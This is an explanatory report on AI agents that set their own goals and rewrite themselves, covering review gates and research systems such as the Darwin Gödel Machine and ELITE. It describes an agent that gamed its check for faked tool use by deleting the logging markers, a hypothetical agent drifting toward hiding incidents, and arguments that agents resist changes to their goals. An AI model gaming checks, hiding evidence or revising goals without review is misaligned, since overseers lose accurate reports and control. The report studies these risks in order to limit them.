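# AI Systems That Set Their Own Goals and Modify Themselves: The Risk Argument and the Proposed Limits

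## Self-set goals, self-modification and the review between them

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as reading files, running commands and sending messages, then checking the results and trying again. Ordinarily a person supplies the goal and engineers supply the program, but some agents set goals that nobody gave them, and some make lasting changes to their own memory, instructions or code. When one agent does both, and nobody reviews the goal or the change before it takes effect, people lose two chances to notice that something is going wrong. How worrying this is depends on what counts as the agent's own goal and as a change to the agent itself.

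Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of maintaining its online booking service, with a single instruction to keep the service reliable. The agent can read logs and alarms, restart servers, edit configuration files and keep notes from one night to the next. Microsoft offers a similar agent, the Azure SRE Agent. In Microsoft's example, an alarm goes off at 3:47 a.m. because a server is running short of memory, and the agent acknowledges the alarm and starts investigating while the engineer sleeps. Microsoft also advertises that the agent remembers every investigation and runs background analysis when nobody is asking it anything. The booking company's agent is hypothetical, so it can have any further abilities the argument requires.

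### Where a goal comes from

Goal origination means that a system produces a goal that no person gave it. The mildest form is a subgoal: an alarm sounds, and the agent works out that it must free some memory to keep the service up. A stronger form is a new task within a fixed purpose. With no alarm sounding, the agent reads through a month of logs, concludes that slow database queries are the next threat to reliability, and starts speeding them up. The strongest form is a revised purpose, in which the agent comes to work for something other than what the company wrote. For example, it might aim for a low number of recorded incidents instead of reliability. These goals overlap heavily, but they conflict when the quickest way to keep the number low is to leave an incident unrecorded. The agent doesn't have to make this switch all at once. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative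 and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "goal drift" for a gradual slide away from the intended objective as interactions accumulate.

The root goal is the one line that the company approved, and a self-set goal is any goal that the agent both produces and adopts. An engineer can ask whether a subgoal or a new task serves the root goal, and an agent that works properly checks the same thing. After a revision of purpose, the engineer can still ask, but the agent no longer acts on the answer. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related distinction between weak autonomy, where an agent chooses the means to goals that come from outside, and strong autonomy, where it defines its own goals and values and can rebuild its standards of evaluation. These terms cover the two ends but leave the middle degree, where awkward cases arise, without a name.

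In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that "sets and attempts to achieve its own goals", which can include subgoals of goals that people provided. He notes that any system with a goal has to figure out how to reach it, and that this already amounts to forming subgoals. By this standard, nearly every planning program sets its own goals. In contrast, *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, has the human own the goal at all five levels of autonomy. As the level rises, the agent takes over execution, then forming tasks, then breaking down goals, then interpreting them.

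Both views are partly right. Freeing the memory was a new goal, but it was justified only by the task, and it lapses once the alarm clears. It therefore counts as the mildest kind of goal origination, and an agent that produces no other kind is still working on assigned goals. If such an agent counted as setting its own goals, every planner would too, and the term would no longer distinguish between systems.

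Subgoals can still be harmful. Bengio's worry is largely about them, because the ability to control one's surroundings helps with many different goals and so arises naturally as a step toward them. Suppose the maintenance agent decides that reliability requires spare capacity and starts renting extra servers every month. This goal outlasts any alarm. The agent is also spending money that the task never mentioned, which may exceed its permissions, meaning the actions and resources that something outside the agent allows it to use. A sensible test is whether the goal ends when the task ends and fits within the agent's existing permissions. A goal that fails either condition is a new task, even if the planner calls it a subgoal.

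The scheduled agent is a harder case. Every half hour, if no alarm is open, a timer starts the maintenance agent with the instruction "find something useful to do". This is goal origination of the middle degree, because a person set the timer and supplied a broad purpose, but the agent chooses the task, and "useful" rules out very little. In the scheduled tasks that Microsoft offers, by contrast, a person describes the work in plain language and the agent runs it at the set time. An instruction such as "check the security certificates every Monday" leaves the agent to choose only the steps.

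Being woken by a timer does not determine whether an agent sets its own goals. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) uses the term "activation problem" for the question of whether and how an agent should act now, when nobody has just asked it to. An agent can wake itself without choosing a new goal, for example to honour a commitment that its user gave it months ago. An agent that a timer wakes can also choose a task nobody has thought of.

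Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run, with a memory that lasted between cycles and the message "You have no external task and can do what you want". In seven of the eighteen runs, the agent immediately invented a project and managed it. One decided to build a knowledge base, studied the behaviour of ant colonies, designed an algorithm with "negative pheromones", wrote code for it and then looked for bugs in that code. In the other eleven runs, the agents studied themselves, by experiment or by philosophising. However, the prompt also told the agents that they must proactively choose what to explore, and their only tools were the memory and messages to an operator. The runs therefore show that models will find themselves something to do when they are told to.

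Agents may not set their own goals when pushed less insistently to do so. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools, messaging and a scheduler. A periodic "heartbeat" woke each agent every thirty minutes to work through a checklist, to which it could have added its own next steps. The agents rarely if ever did so. They asked their operators for detailed instructions, in one case even after an operator had told the agent to act autonomously. The scheduler was faulty for part of the study, which may explain some of this, but the researchers saw no such initiative after it was repaired either. Current versions of OpenClaw replace the heartbeat with an ordinary scheduled job, a "Proactive check" that also runs every thirty minutes by default (*Heartbeat migration*).

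*OpenClaw AI Agents*, a web page by Bau Lab, the Northeastern University group behind much of the same work, describes agents that found their browser was missing some software libraries, installed them, and wrote a startup script to prevent the problem from recurring. They also repaired a crashed mail connection at 3 a.m. without being asked. Shapira and colleagues, however, report that people had to install the browser tool's dependencies by hand and that reliable self-configuration was the exception. Their account deserves more weight, since the web page is a showcase and appears to count itself among the things the agents built. The startup script still matters because it remained in place afterward, whether the agent wrote it for a goal of its own or as a step in somebody's task.

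### What counts as changing itself

Self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to whatever determines its later behaviour. If the maintenance agent writes a faulty configuration file, reads the error message and corrects the file, it has not modified itself, because it will make the same mistake tomorrow. If it also writes itself a note about the mistake and consults the note from then on, it has. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction between updates that persistently affect how the agent behaves and instructions that affect it only temporarily. The survey also requires that the update come from the agent's own experience and that the agent have some means of starting its own learning. A model that engineers retrain every Friday on data they have picked out is therefore not modifying itself.

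Kinds of self-modification differ in what they change. In *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, Yang (2026) assigns a typical level of risk to most of them.

| What changes | In the maintenance agent | Risk, according to Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | It notes that the Monday traffic peak looks like a fault and is not one | Low to moderate |
| Tools | It writes a restart script and keeps it for later nights | Moderate |
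| Instructions | It edits its own rule about which alarms deserve an investigation | Moderate to high |
| Code | It rewrites the part of its program that decides when to retry a failed command | No separate rating |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | It trains its language model on records of its past repairs | High |
| Improvement procedure | It changes how it finds and tests changes to itself | High to very high |

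Existing systems in the code row include the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own source code. Yang calls a process recursive only in the last row, where an accepted change alters the mechanism that produces later changes.

The ratings are one designer's judgement, in a proposal that reports no implementation, and their order is less firm than it looks. In OpenClaw, an agent's persona and operating instructions are stored in plain-text files that the model receives on every turn. The agent can edit all of them, so a new sentence in a text file may alter what it does next as surely as new code would. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the same content can be harmless as passing context, unsafe as a stored memory and critical once it becomes a workflow rule. For example, the maintenance agent's note about Monday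 traffic saves some time if the agent reads it as an observation, but if the agent treats its notes as orders, the same note switches off the alarms on Mondays.

### The loop, and where a reviewer can stand

Put the two abilities together and the maintenance agent can go round as follows.

1. It observes. Over the past month, nine alarms in ten came to nothing.
2. It proposes a goal: spend less time on false alarms.
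3. It adopts the goal and begins to put effort into it.
4. It proposes a change to itself, a new instruction to skip any alarm that clears within five minutes.
5. An evaluator scores the change. An evaluator is whatever decides whether a change is worth keeping, and here it is a program that replays last month's alarms under the new rule. The rule saves hours and misses no outage.
6. It installs the new instruction in place of the old one.
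7. It begins again as the changed system. Next month's investigations cover only the alarms that the rule let through, and the agent draws its next goal from those.

Although no step here looks alarming, the agent will not propose a fix if four-minute outages start to occur, because they will not appear in the record it studies.

Chen and colleagues express the self-modifying part of such a loop in symbols. An agent A(t) receives a goal g(t), acts, and gets feedback. A proposal mechanism turns the feedback into a set of candidate updates, a selection rule picks one or none, and committing the chosen update yields the next agent, A(t+1). Because the goal is an input to every round, their formulation covers self-modification but not where goals come from. Describing the maintenance agent requires adding a line to their formulation, in which g(t+1) depends on A(t+1) and on what A(t+1) observes.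 An update then affects later behaviour through both how the agent pursues its goals and which goals it picks.

A review gate is a point at which a proposed goal or change waits until a person, or a check the system cannot alter, accepts it. The two natural places for a gate are between proposing a goal and adopting it (steps 2 and 3) and between evaluating a change and installing it (steps 5 and 6). The two gates catch different faults. Most engineers would approve the goal "spend less time on false alarms", so only someone who reads the five-minute rule at the second gate has a chance of objecting. If the agent had instead proposed to keep recorded incidents low, a reviewer would have needed to stop the goal itself at the first gate, because each change made to pursue it might pass a test.

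Review can prevent a bad change from taking effect only if the change waits for approval. If an engineer reads a log on Friday of changes that have been live since Tuesday, the log is useful, but the review came too late to block them. Adding an evaluator does not guarantee this control either. Chen and colleagues keep a candidate's usefulness score separate from the evidence that authorises its adoption, because an update's local success does not justify wider use. The replay program also cannot serve as an independent check if the maintenance agent can edit it. Yang's design therefore puts permissions, the evaluator's policy, the audit records and the shutdown mechanism where the agent cannot write to them.

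In today's products, human review tends to apply to an agent's actions rather than to how it sets goals or modifies itself. In "review" mode, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent proposes an action and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. This applies only to operations on the cloud infrastructure; the agent sends emails, posts to chat and queries outside data without approval unless the customer adds further controls. Incident plans and scheduled tasks default to "autonomous" mode, in which the agent doesn't wait for approval. Permission is separate from approval, and a restart in review mode needs both. An engineer can approve every restart the maintenance agent proposes without ever seeing the rule it uses to decide what to investigate.

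An unreviewed loop is a cycle in which an AI system's self-set goals lead to self-modifications, which then shape its next goals, with no human review gate at any point. A replay program that the agent cannot alter would be a worthwhile review gate, but a loop that relies on it alone is still unreviewed because no human does the reviewing.

### Four arrangements, and one loose word

The possibilities differ in who chooses the task and whether the system changes. Ordinary subgoals count as assigned goals, for the reason already given.

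| | Fixed system | Self-modifying system |
|---|---|---|
| **Assigned goals** | Engineers tell the agent to clear a memory alarm. It plans the steps and clears it, and next morning nothing about the agent has changed. | Engineers tell the agent to make restarts faster. It writes a better restart script and keeps it. |
| **Self-set goals** | With no alarm open, the agent decides to hunt for slow queries. It fixes some, and keeps no lesson from the work. | The agent decides to cut false alarms, rewrites its own alarm rule, and chooses its next goal under the new rule. |

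The bottom-right cell is where an unreviewed loop can occur, though a person can still review an agent in that cell at both gates. A system's cell also depends on how it behaves in use. OpenClaw's design would allow an agent to be in the bottom-right cell on its first day, but in the study by Shapira and colleagues, people initiated most of what the agents did, so the agents stayed largely in the top row.

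The label "autonomous" doesn't distinguish the bottom-right agent clearly, because an agent can be called autonomous without choosing its own goals. Microsoft's autonomous mode means only that the agent acts without waiting for approval, which describes plenty of agents in the top-left cell. The highest level in *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) is the "fully autonomous system", but the user still specifies its task. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) ranks agents by how much remains for the user to do. At the top of that scale, the user only observes while the agent makes all the decisions, but this leaves open whether those decisions include choosing the goal.

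Some writers do include goal-setting in autonomy. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* treats generating and refining goals as a key aspect of it. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) finds the same sense in earlier work by Luck and d'Inverno, where agents generate goals from their own motivations, and contrasts it with autonomy as independence from other agents. Neither sense requires an agent to change itself. *Challenges for artificial cognitive systems* (2025) adds self-modification, but puts it on a single scale that runs from imposed goals, through new goals, to systems that change themselves and then their goals. The top-right cell does not fit on that scale, because an agent can rewrite its tools without ever choosing a task.

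Ferreira uses yet another criterion, by which an agent is autonomous when nobody holds a mandate over it that they could revoke, regardless of where its goals came from. By that test, the maintenance agent in the bottom-right cell is not autonomous as long as it acts under a mandate that the company can withdraw. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy, which matters because the degree helps determine what oversight a system needs. An engineer who sees "autonomous" on the maintenance agent's settings page learns that it will restart a server without waiting, but not whether it chose tonight's task itself or rewrote its alarm rule last week.

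## How existing systems choose their own tasks and rewrite themselves

Researchers have built AI systems that invent their own tasks, and others that rewrite their own programs. Because the researchers publish the algorithms, outsiders can check what each system can choose and what it can and cannot change. Nearly all of these systems write code or solve problems stated as code, where a computer can easily check the result. The ideas behind them predate language models, and two of the most influential come from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

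### Proof before change

Schmidhuber first described the Gödel machine in 2003. It is a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites. Its designers supply a utility function, which adds up the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its surroundings. One part of the program acts in the world while another, the proof searcher, works through possible proofs from those axioms. The machine adopts a rewrite only once it has proved that

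expected utility if it switches to the new code now > expected utility if it keeps the old code and goes on searching.

Suppose the proof searcher finds a rewrite that would double the machine's speed. Greater speed alone does not justify the switch, because another hour of searching might find something better that the first rewrite would interfere with. The proof has to account for that possibility, which is why Schmidhuber could argue that the machine never settles for a merely local improvement. His guarantee holds only if the axioms are true, and it covers only improvements whose proofs can be found. The machine always evaluates a rewrite using its current utility function, even when the rewrite would change that function.

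No practical system works this way. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can formally prove that a change to a real AI system will help. The paper's example is a coding agent that gains a seemingly useful tool for running tests. The tool's effect depends on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another.

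The Gödel machine chooses its rewrites but need not invent tasks. Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2013) does both. It searches through pairs of a new task and a modification to the current problem solver, trying the simplest pairs first. It accepts a pair if the modified solver can do the new task and everything in its existing repertoire, while the old solver could not do the new task. For example, if the current solver can add two-digit numbers, PowerPlay might try the task of adding three-digit numbers together with a code change that makes this possible. If the change breaks two-digit addition, PowerPlay rejects the pair.

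The solver in a PowerPlay system therefore chooses what to learn next, while the designers define what counts as having learned it. Their rule forbids the solver from losing earlier skills but doesn't require new skills to be useful, so the system could follow the rule for years while acquiring skills that nobody wants.

### A model that writes its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a single language model propose problems, solve them and train on the results. They started with an ordinary pretrained model and added no human-written problems. Each problem involves a short Python program. In two of the three types, the solver sees the program and must either predict its output for a given input or find an input that produces a given output. In the third, it sees examples of inputs and outputs and must write the program.

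The model earns rewards in both roles, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights so that it does more of whatever earned them. As solver, it earns a reward for a correct answer. As proposer, it earns a reward that depends on how the solver fares over several attempts at the proposed problem:

proposer's reward = 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds; otherwise 1 − the solver's success rate.

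The proposer's reward is 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, 0.125 if it succeeds in seven, and zero if it never succeeds. The proposer therefore learns to write problems that are hard for the current model but that it can still solve some of the time. As the solver improves, problems that used to bring a high reward no longer do.

All of this depends on a code executor, a program that runs Python and reports the result. The executor runs each proposed program to check that it works, avoids forbidden operations and gives the same output every time. It then supplies the correct answer and marks the solver's attempts against it. If a problem asks for an input, any input that produces the right output counts as correct. Using the executor prevents one obvious failure, in which a model that sets and marks its own problems drifts into rewarding mistakes, but it also limits the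 model to problems that a Python program can mark.

Zhao and colleagues reported some reasoning that worried them, which they called an "uh-oh moment". While devising a problem, a version of the system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Part of this describes the proposer's job, since its reward rises when the solver struggles. But the reward does not depend on humans, and nobody had asked the model to compete with them. The passage is weak evidence that the model had acquired a new goal, because it is a single example and the model acted on it only by writing a convoluted Python function. It does illustrate that a system's reasoning about a task it sets itself can go beyond what its designers asked for, even when the task is harmless.

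Absolute Zero sets goals of the middle degree described earlier, since it creates new tasks within a fixed purpose, and it modifies its own weights as a result. Zhao and colleagues kept control of the reward formulas, the three types of problem, the executor and the training procedure.

### Rewriting the code

Changing an agent's code is cheaper than retraining its model, and the results are easier to read. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, took this approach a long way. They wrote an agent that can inspect its own program while it is running and replace parts of it on the spot. Most earlier agents of this kind had a fixed improvement procedure that updated the method for solving tasks. Here the procedure can rewrite itself too. In their notation, π is the agent's method for solving tasks, I is its improvement procedure, g is the goal, and r is the score that a utility function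 U assigns to the current method in the environment E:

π(t+1), I(t+1) = I(t) applied to π(t), I(t), r(t) and g, where r(t) = U(E, π(t)).

Both π and I have a new time index on the left side of the equation, so both can change in every round. The goal g and U have no index, so they stay fixed. People write the goal, such as solving a set of mathematics problems as accurately as possible, and supply the scoring. On a multilingual mathematics benchmark, a restricted version of the agent using GPT-3.5 reached 64.2%, compared with 53.4% for the best system with a fixed improvement procedure.

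The algorithm has no step in which something outside the agent accepts or rejects a change. The agent may call the scoring function, but it decides for itself whether its logic has improved and whether to continue. Humans control the agent's purpose but mostly not the rule for accepting changes, which is the reverse of PowerPlay.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced Schmidhuber's proof requirement with a test. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts from one simple coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. It builds an archive of descendants, each a complete agent with its own version of the code. One iteration on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from Python projects, typically goes as follows.

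1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. It takes the log of a task that the parent failed. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log together with the parent's code, the parent's attempted solution and the hidden tests that the solution failed.
3. The o1 model proposes one general improvement to the agent and writes it up as a request of the sort a software engineer might receive.
4. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
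5. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and stronger children go on to attempt more.
6. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

A child can join the archive with a lower score than its parent. Scores come in at the first step, where each agent has a weight that determines its chance of becoming a parent. With α as the share of tasks the agent solves and n as the number of working children it already has,

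weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a selection weight of 0.5. After four working children, its weight falls to 0.1, which is still about twice that of an agent with no children that solves a fifth of its tasks. Every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of being selected. On SWE-bench, the line that led to the best agent included two children that scored below their parents, and a search that always chose the highest scorer might have abandoned that line.

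After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The language models stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the code around them. These changes included an editing tool that replaces a particular string instead of the whole file, and a step that generates several attempts and has a model choose among them.

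Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent edits every descendant | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance the most, because one bad edit then makes all later improvements harder. Letting agents edit themselves also seems to help, although a single SWE-bench run takes two weeks and costs about $22,000, so it is expensive to repeat. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

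The Darwin Gödel Machine selects the next feature to build, though the choice is split among a random draw, the o1 model and the parent agent that interprets the request. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to having the agent make its own diagnosis. They kept the language models, the benchmarks, the management of the archive and the formula for picking parents fixed, and they ran everything in isolated environments with time limits. Within those limits, the researchers monitored the changes and could trace them afterward, but no person approved a feature before the parent built it or a child before it entered the archive. The system is therefore a real but narrow example of an unreviewed loop in which a proposed feature leads to a change in the code, and the changed agent's failures lead to the next proposal.

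### The agent that removed the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied the same system to a different problem. When its context grew very long, the model inside their agents (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) sometimes made up tool use. It would write a command and a plausible result, such as a report that six tests had passed, as ordinary text without running anything.

To score agents on whether they faked tool use, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the model's text contained the markers, the model was imitating tool use, and the agent lost points. A second part of the score rewarded agents that actually used tools. The total score was averaged over three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

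The checking function detected invented tool use by looking for markers in the model's text. Over 150 iterations, one line of agents reached a score of 1.67 out of 2.0 without disabling the check, partly by adding a filter that removed invented tool use from the output. Another agent scored 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers into the log. The function then found no markers and reported no invented tool use, although the model was still inventing it.

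The edit replaced the markers with a neater record of the same tool calls, and a programmer could easily take it for tidying up. The edit does not establish that the agent meant to deceive the check. Once it appeared, its score was enough for the system to favour it, whatever the agent intended. People set the goal of reducing invented tool use, and that remained the official goal throughout. The weakness was that the evaluator relied on evidence produced by code the agent could rewrite. Zhang and colleagues saw more gaming when agents could read the checking functions, so hiding them helped, but it did not fix this weakness.

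### Whether failures steer the edits

In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) went back to the public logs in October 2026 to test whether the scores rise because the agent studies its mistakes and fixes them. The system draws the failed task at random, so if that failure shapes the edit, the child should repair it more often than it repairs the parent's other failures.

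Child agents did not repair the failures that had prompted their modifications more often than they repaired other failures. Across the 145 modifications that met the conditions for the test, they repaired the prompting failure in 12 cases (8.3%), when chance alone would have produced about 16. The repair rate for other failures was 11.6%, a difference compatible with zero. The test would probably have detected an advantage of eight percentage points, but it could have missed a much smaller one. In one run, three different failures in two software projects led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

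The instructions to o1 could explain part of this result. They call for an improvement that is not specific to the failed task, and an edit that helps equally with every failure will show no special effect on the one that prompted it. A null result therefore doesn't settle whether the diagnosis was right or whether the edit was useful, but it is evidence against the idea that the system works through its own mistakes one at a time.

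The logs also contain goals that the designers wrote. If at least a tenth of a parent's SWE-bench attempts had ended in an empty patch, meaning no change to the code, the next edit had a one-in-four chance of being given the goal "solve empty patches". Further random draws could assign "solve stochasticity" or, if the parent had overrun the model's context limit, "solve context length". The system picked a failed task to diagnose only if none of these goals came up. Chance therefore decided whether an eligible parent pursued a goal written by a person or one that the system worked out for itself, which comes close to an experiment comparing the two ways of choosing goals.

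Across the three SWE-bench runs, edits with a designer's goal raised the score by an average of 0.34 percentage points, and self-diagnosed edits raised it by 0.33. Every working child with the empty-patch goal reduced its parent's rate of empty patches. But the context-length goal produced a working, adequately tested child in only 18% of attempts, compared with 40% for other edits, so counting only those children overstates how well that goal worked. Counting all attempts, Rong He found only weak evidence that naming a goal made the intended improvement more likely.

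The near-tie between the two averages suggests that the goal behind an edit mattered little to the score, and that something else produced the climb from 20% to 50%. It does not show that goals from people and goals from the system are equally good, because both averages are tiny next to the noise. A typical edit in the main run repaired about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six, and only a few dozen attempts used designers' goals.

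Luck and selection could explain the improvement in the main run. Rong He simulated that run with edits whose true average effect was zero, keeping the measured spread of effects and the system's own rules for choosing parents. The best simulated agent typically reached 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Because the simulation takes its settings from the same run, it establishes only that this explanation is sufficient. Self-editing did have one advantage in the logs: 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing. But there was no sign that better agents made better edits.

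Feedback can steer a model's edits to its own instructions without improving its overall performance. Rong He showed a small open model, Qwen3-4B, one question it had failed along with the correct answer, and asked it to revise its own instructions. The revised instructions fixed that question 52% of the time and other failures 27% of the time. When the original instructions had little wrong with them, these revisions lowered the overall score by 19 points, because they broke far more correct answers than they fixed. Many of the losses came from rewriting a line about the length and format of answers. When the original instructions contained planted errors that caused many failures, the revisions raised the score by about five points.

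If selection mostly determines how a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine develops, the score used for selection matters more than the stated goal of any single edit. A person who approved every proposed feature would then have approved many sensible requests that had little influence on what the system became.

### Improvement without task scores

Testing every child agent is slow and expensive, and it favors agents that suit the test. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) describes ELITE, a system that removes benchmark tasks from the loop. Schmidhuber, who once required a proof before every change, is a co-author.

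In each generation, a language model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements, each naming a limitation in the code and a way to fix it. The agent implements the seven separately, starting from the same parent so that the results are easy to compare. It then checks the seven versions for parts that complement, duplicate or conflict with one another, and combines the parts it judges best into a single descendant. How well any version solves programming tasks does not affect which parts are chosen or whether the descendant is accepted.

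The model's judgement from reading the code, together with fixed checks written by the researchers, replaces the test. Before the merger, the checks confirm that each version compiles, loads its tools and stays within the files it may modify. Afterward, a stricter set runs a few scripted scenarios to confirm that the merged agent calls its tools in a valid order and does not run indefinitely. If the merged agent fails, the parent stays in place for another generation.

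With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, ten generations of ELITE raised the agent's score on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6%, averaged over three runs. Ren and colleagues measured these scores only after the runs had ended. They also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine from the same starting agent. It reached 86.7% but needed 810 task evaluations and 43 hours, compared with about five hours for ELITE.

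On two other benchmarks, ELITE's agents improved from 64.0% to 73.3% (a subset of SWE-bench Verified) and from 64.0% to 69.3% (a subset of Polyglot). The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents got slightly worse on both, which suggests that they had adapted to the tasks used to select them. In the original study by Zhang and colleagues, however, an agent that evolved on SWE-bench doubled its score on Polyglot, so the new result may be due to a starting agent with less room for general improvement. Each subset has 50 tasks, so ELITE's gain on SWE-bench Verified is about five tasks.

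Without the fixed checks, the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. But the checks establish only that an agent works in the narrow sense. In one run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, two of the five merged agents that passed the checks scored lower than the agents they replaced, and the loop had no way to detect this. When the researchers instead tested all seven versions each time and kept the top scorer, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose to 91.7% in a single run, but the scores on the other two benchmarks were lower than ELITE's.

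The name "evaluation-free" is slightly misleading, because ELITE still uses a language model and some checks as an evaluator. It doesn't measure whether the agent has become better at its job. This may be acceptable for coding agents, because a model with extensive programming knowledge can recognise a good tool from its code. The booking company's maintenance agent is more worrying. Its rule to skip any alarm that clears within five minutes would compile, load and pass a scripted scenario, and a model reviewing the rule might well approve of it because it is simple.

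### What the designers keep

All of these systems have some freedom to choose what to work on next, and all but the Gödel machine have been run. None of them chooses its ultimate purpose, except in a weak sense PowerPlay, whose only purpose is to collect new skills. Most also cannot rewrite the test that their changes must pass, though the missing markers show that an agent may still be able to alter the evidence the test relies on.

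Ren and colleagues survey some newer designs that loosen these limits. Hyperagents, much like the earlier Gödel Agent, puts the method for solving tasks and the method for improving it into one editable program. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the criteria for judging agents evolve along with the agents. Both newer designs still use task results to guide the search.

| System | What it chooses | What it changes | Its purpose | Rule for accepting a change |
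|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theory) | Which rewrites to try to prove | Any of its code | A utility function that people supply at the start | A proof of higher expected utility |
| PowerPlay | New tasks, paired with changes | Its problem solver | To keep adding skills | People's rule: master the new task, lose no old one |
| Absolute Zero | Its own practice problems, of three types | The model's weights | To solve problems about code, as people's reward formulas define it | People's training procedure, with a code executor marking the answers |
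| Gödel Agent | What to rewrite and when to stop | Its code, including the improvement procedure | A goal and a score from people | The agent's own judgement, informed by the score |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The next feature to build | The agent's code | Benchmark performance, chosen by people | People's rules: a child must work, and its score affects its chance of becoming a parent |
| ELITE | Seven improvements and which parts to combine | The agent's code | Better coding, as people's prompts describe it | A model's judgement, then people's fixed checks |

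## Why a system that can revise its goals lacks a fixed test for its changes

The coding agents described so far could rewrite much of themselves, but people chose the score used to judge the rewrites. An agent that can also replace its goal has no such fixed test. It needs a goal to tell a good change from a bad one, so if it adopts a new goal, that goal becomes the standard for later changes. Once the maintenance agent has moved from "keep the service reliable" to "keep recorded incidents low", it will count a rule that hides incidents as an improvement, correctly by its new standard.

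There is a well-known reply to this worry, which is that a capable agent would refuse to make the first move.

### Why an agent might protect its goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, so it serves here as an exact statement of a goal. An agent chooses the action it expects to best serve its current goal. Changing the goal is itself an action, and an agent that switches to a new goal will usually achieve less of its current one, so it leaves the goal alone. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the same paper, gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, perhaps because a malicious arsonist suggested it. Before the change,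 the agent would have rated hardly any outcome worse.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) make the same point in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. A machine that makes paperclips and is considering switching to thumbtacks needs a criterion for choosing between the two goals. Because it has not switched yet, its criterion is still the number of paperclips, so it keeps making paperclips.

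The worry and the reply therefore both rest on the observation that the agent judges a change by its old goal beforehand and by its new goal afterward. If its judgments under the old goal are always good, it makes no harmful changes, and it hardly matters that the standard could change. But if it makes even one harmful change, nothing in the agent reverses it.

### Three ways to score a change of goal

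Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized this argument and found that it holds only for agents that calculate value in a particular way. In their model, every action combines a move in the world with a choice of the goal or policy (a rule for picking actions) that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can choose any goal at any time, and nobody reviews the choice.

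Some notation is needed. Let h′ be the history of events once the agent has acted and seen the result. The agent's current goal is u(t) and the goal that the action installs is u(t+1), and each goal gives a score between 0 and 1. The current policy is π, and the policy that the action installs is π(next). V(h′; goal, policy) is the total of all later scores if that goal does the scoring and that policy does the acting. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less, and E is the average over the results the agent considers possible. The agent picks the action with the highest Q, which it can calculate in three ways:

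hedonistic: Q = E[ u(t+1)(h′) + γ V(h′; later goals, π) ]

ignorant: Q = E[ u(t)(h′) + γ V(h′; u(t), π) ]

realistic: Q = E[ u(t)(h′) + γ V(h′; u(t), π(next)) ]

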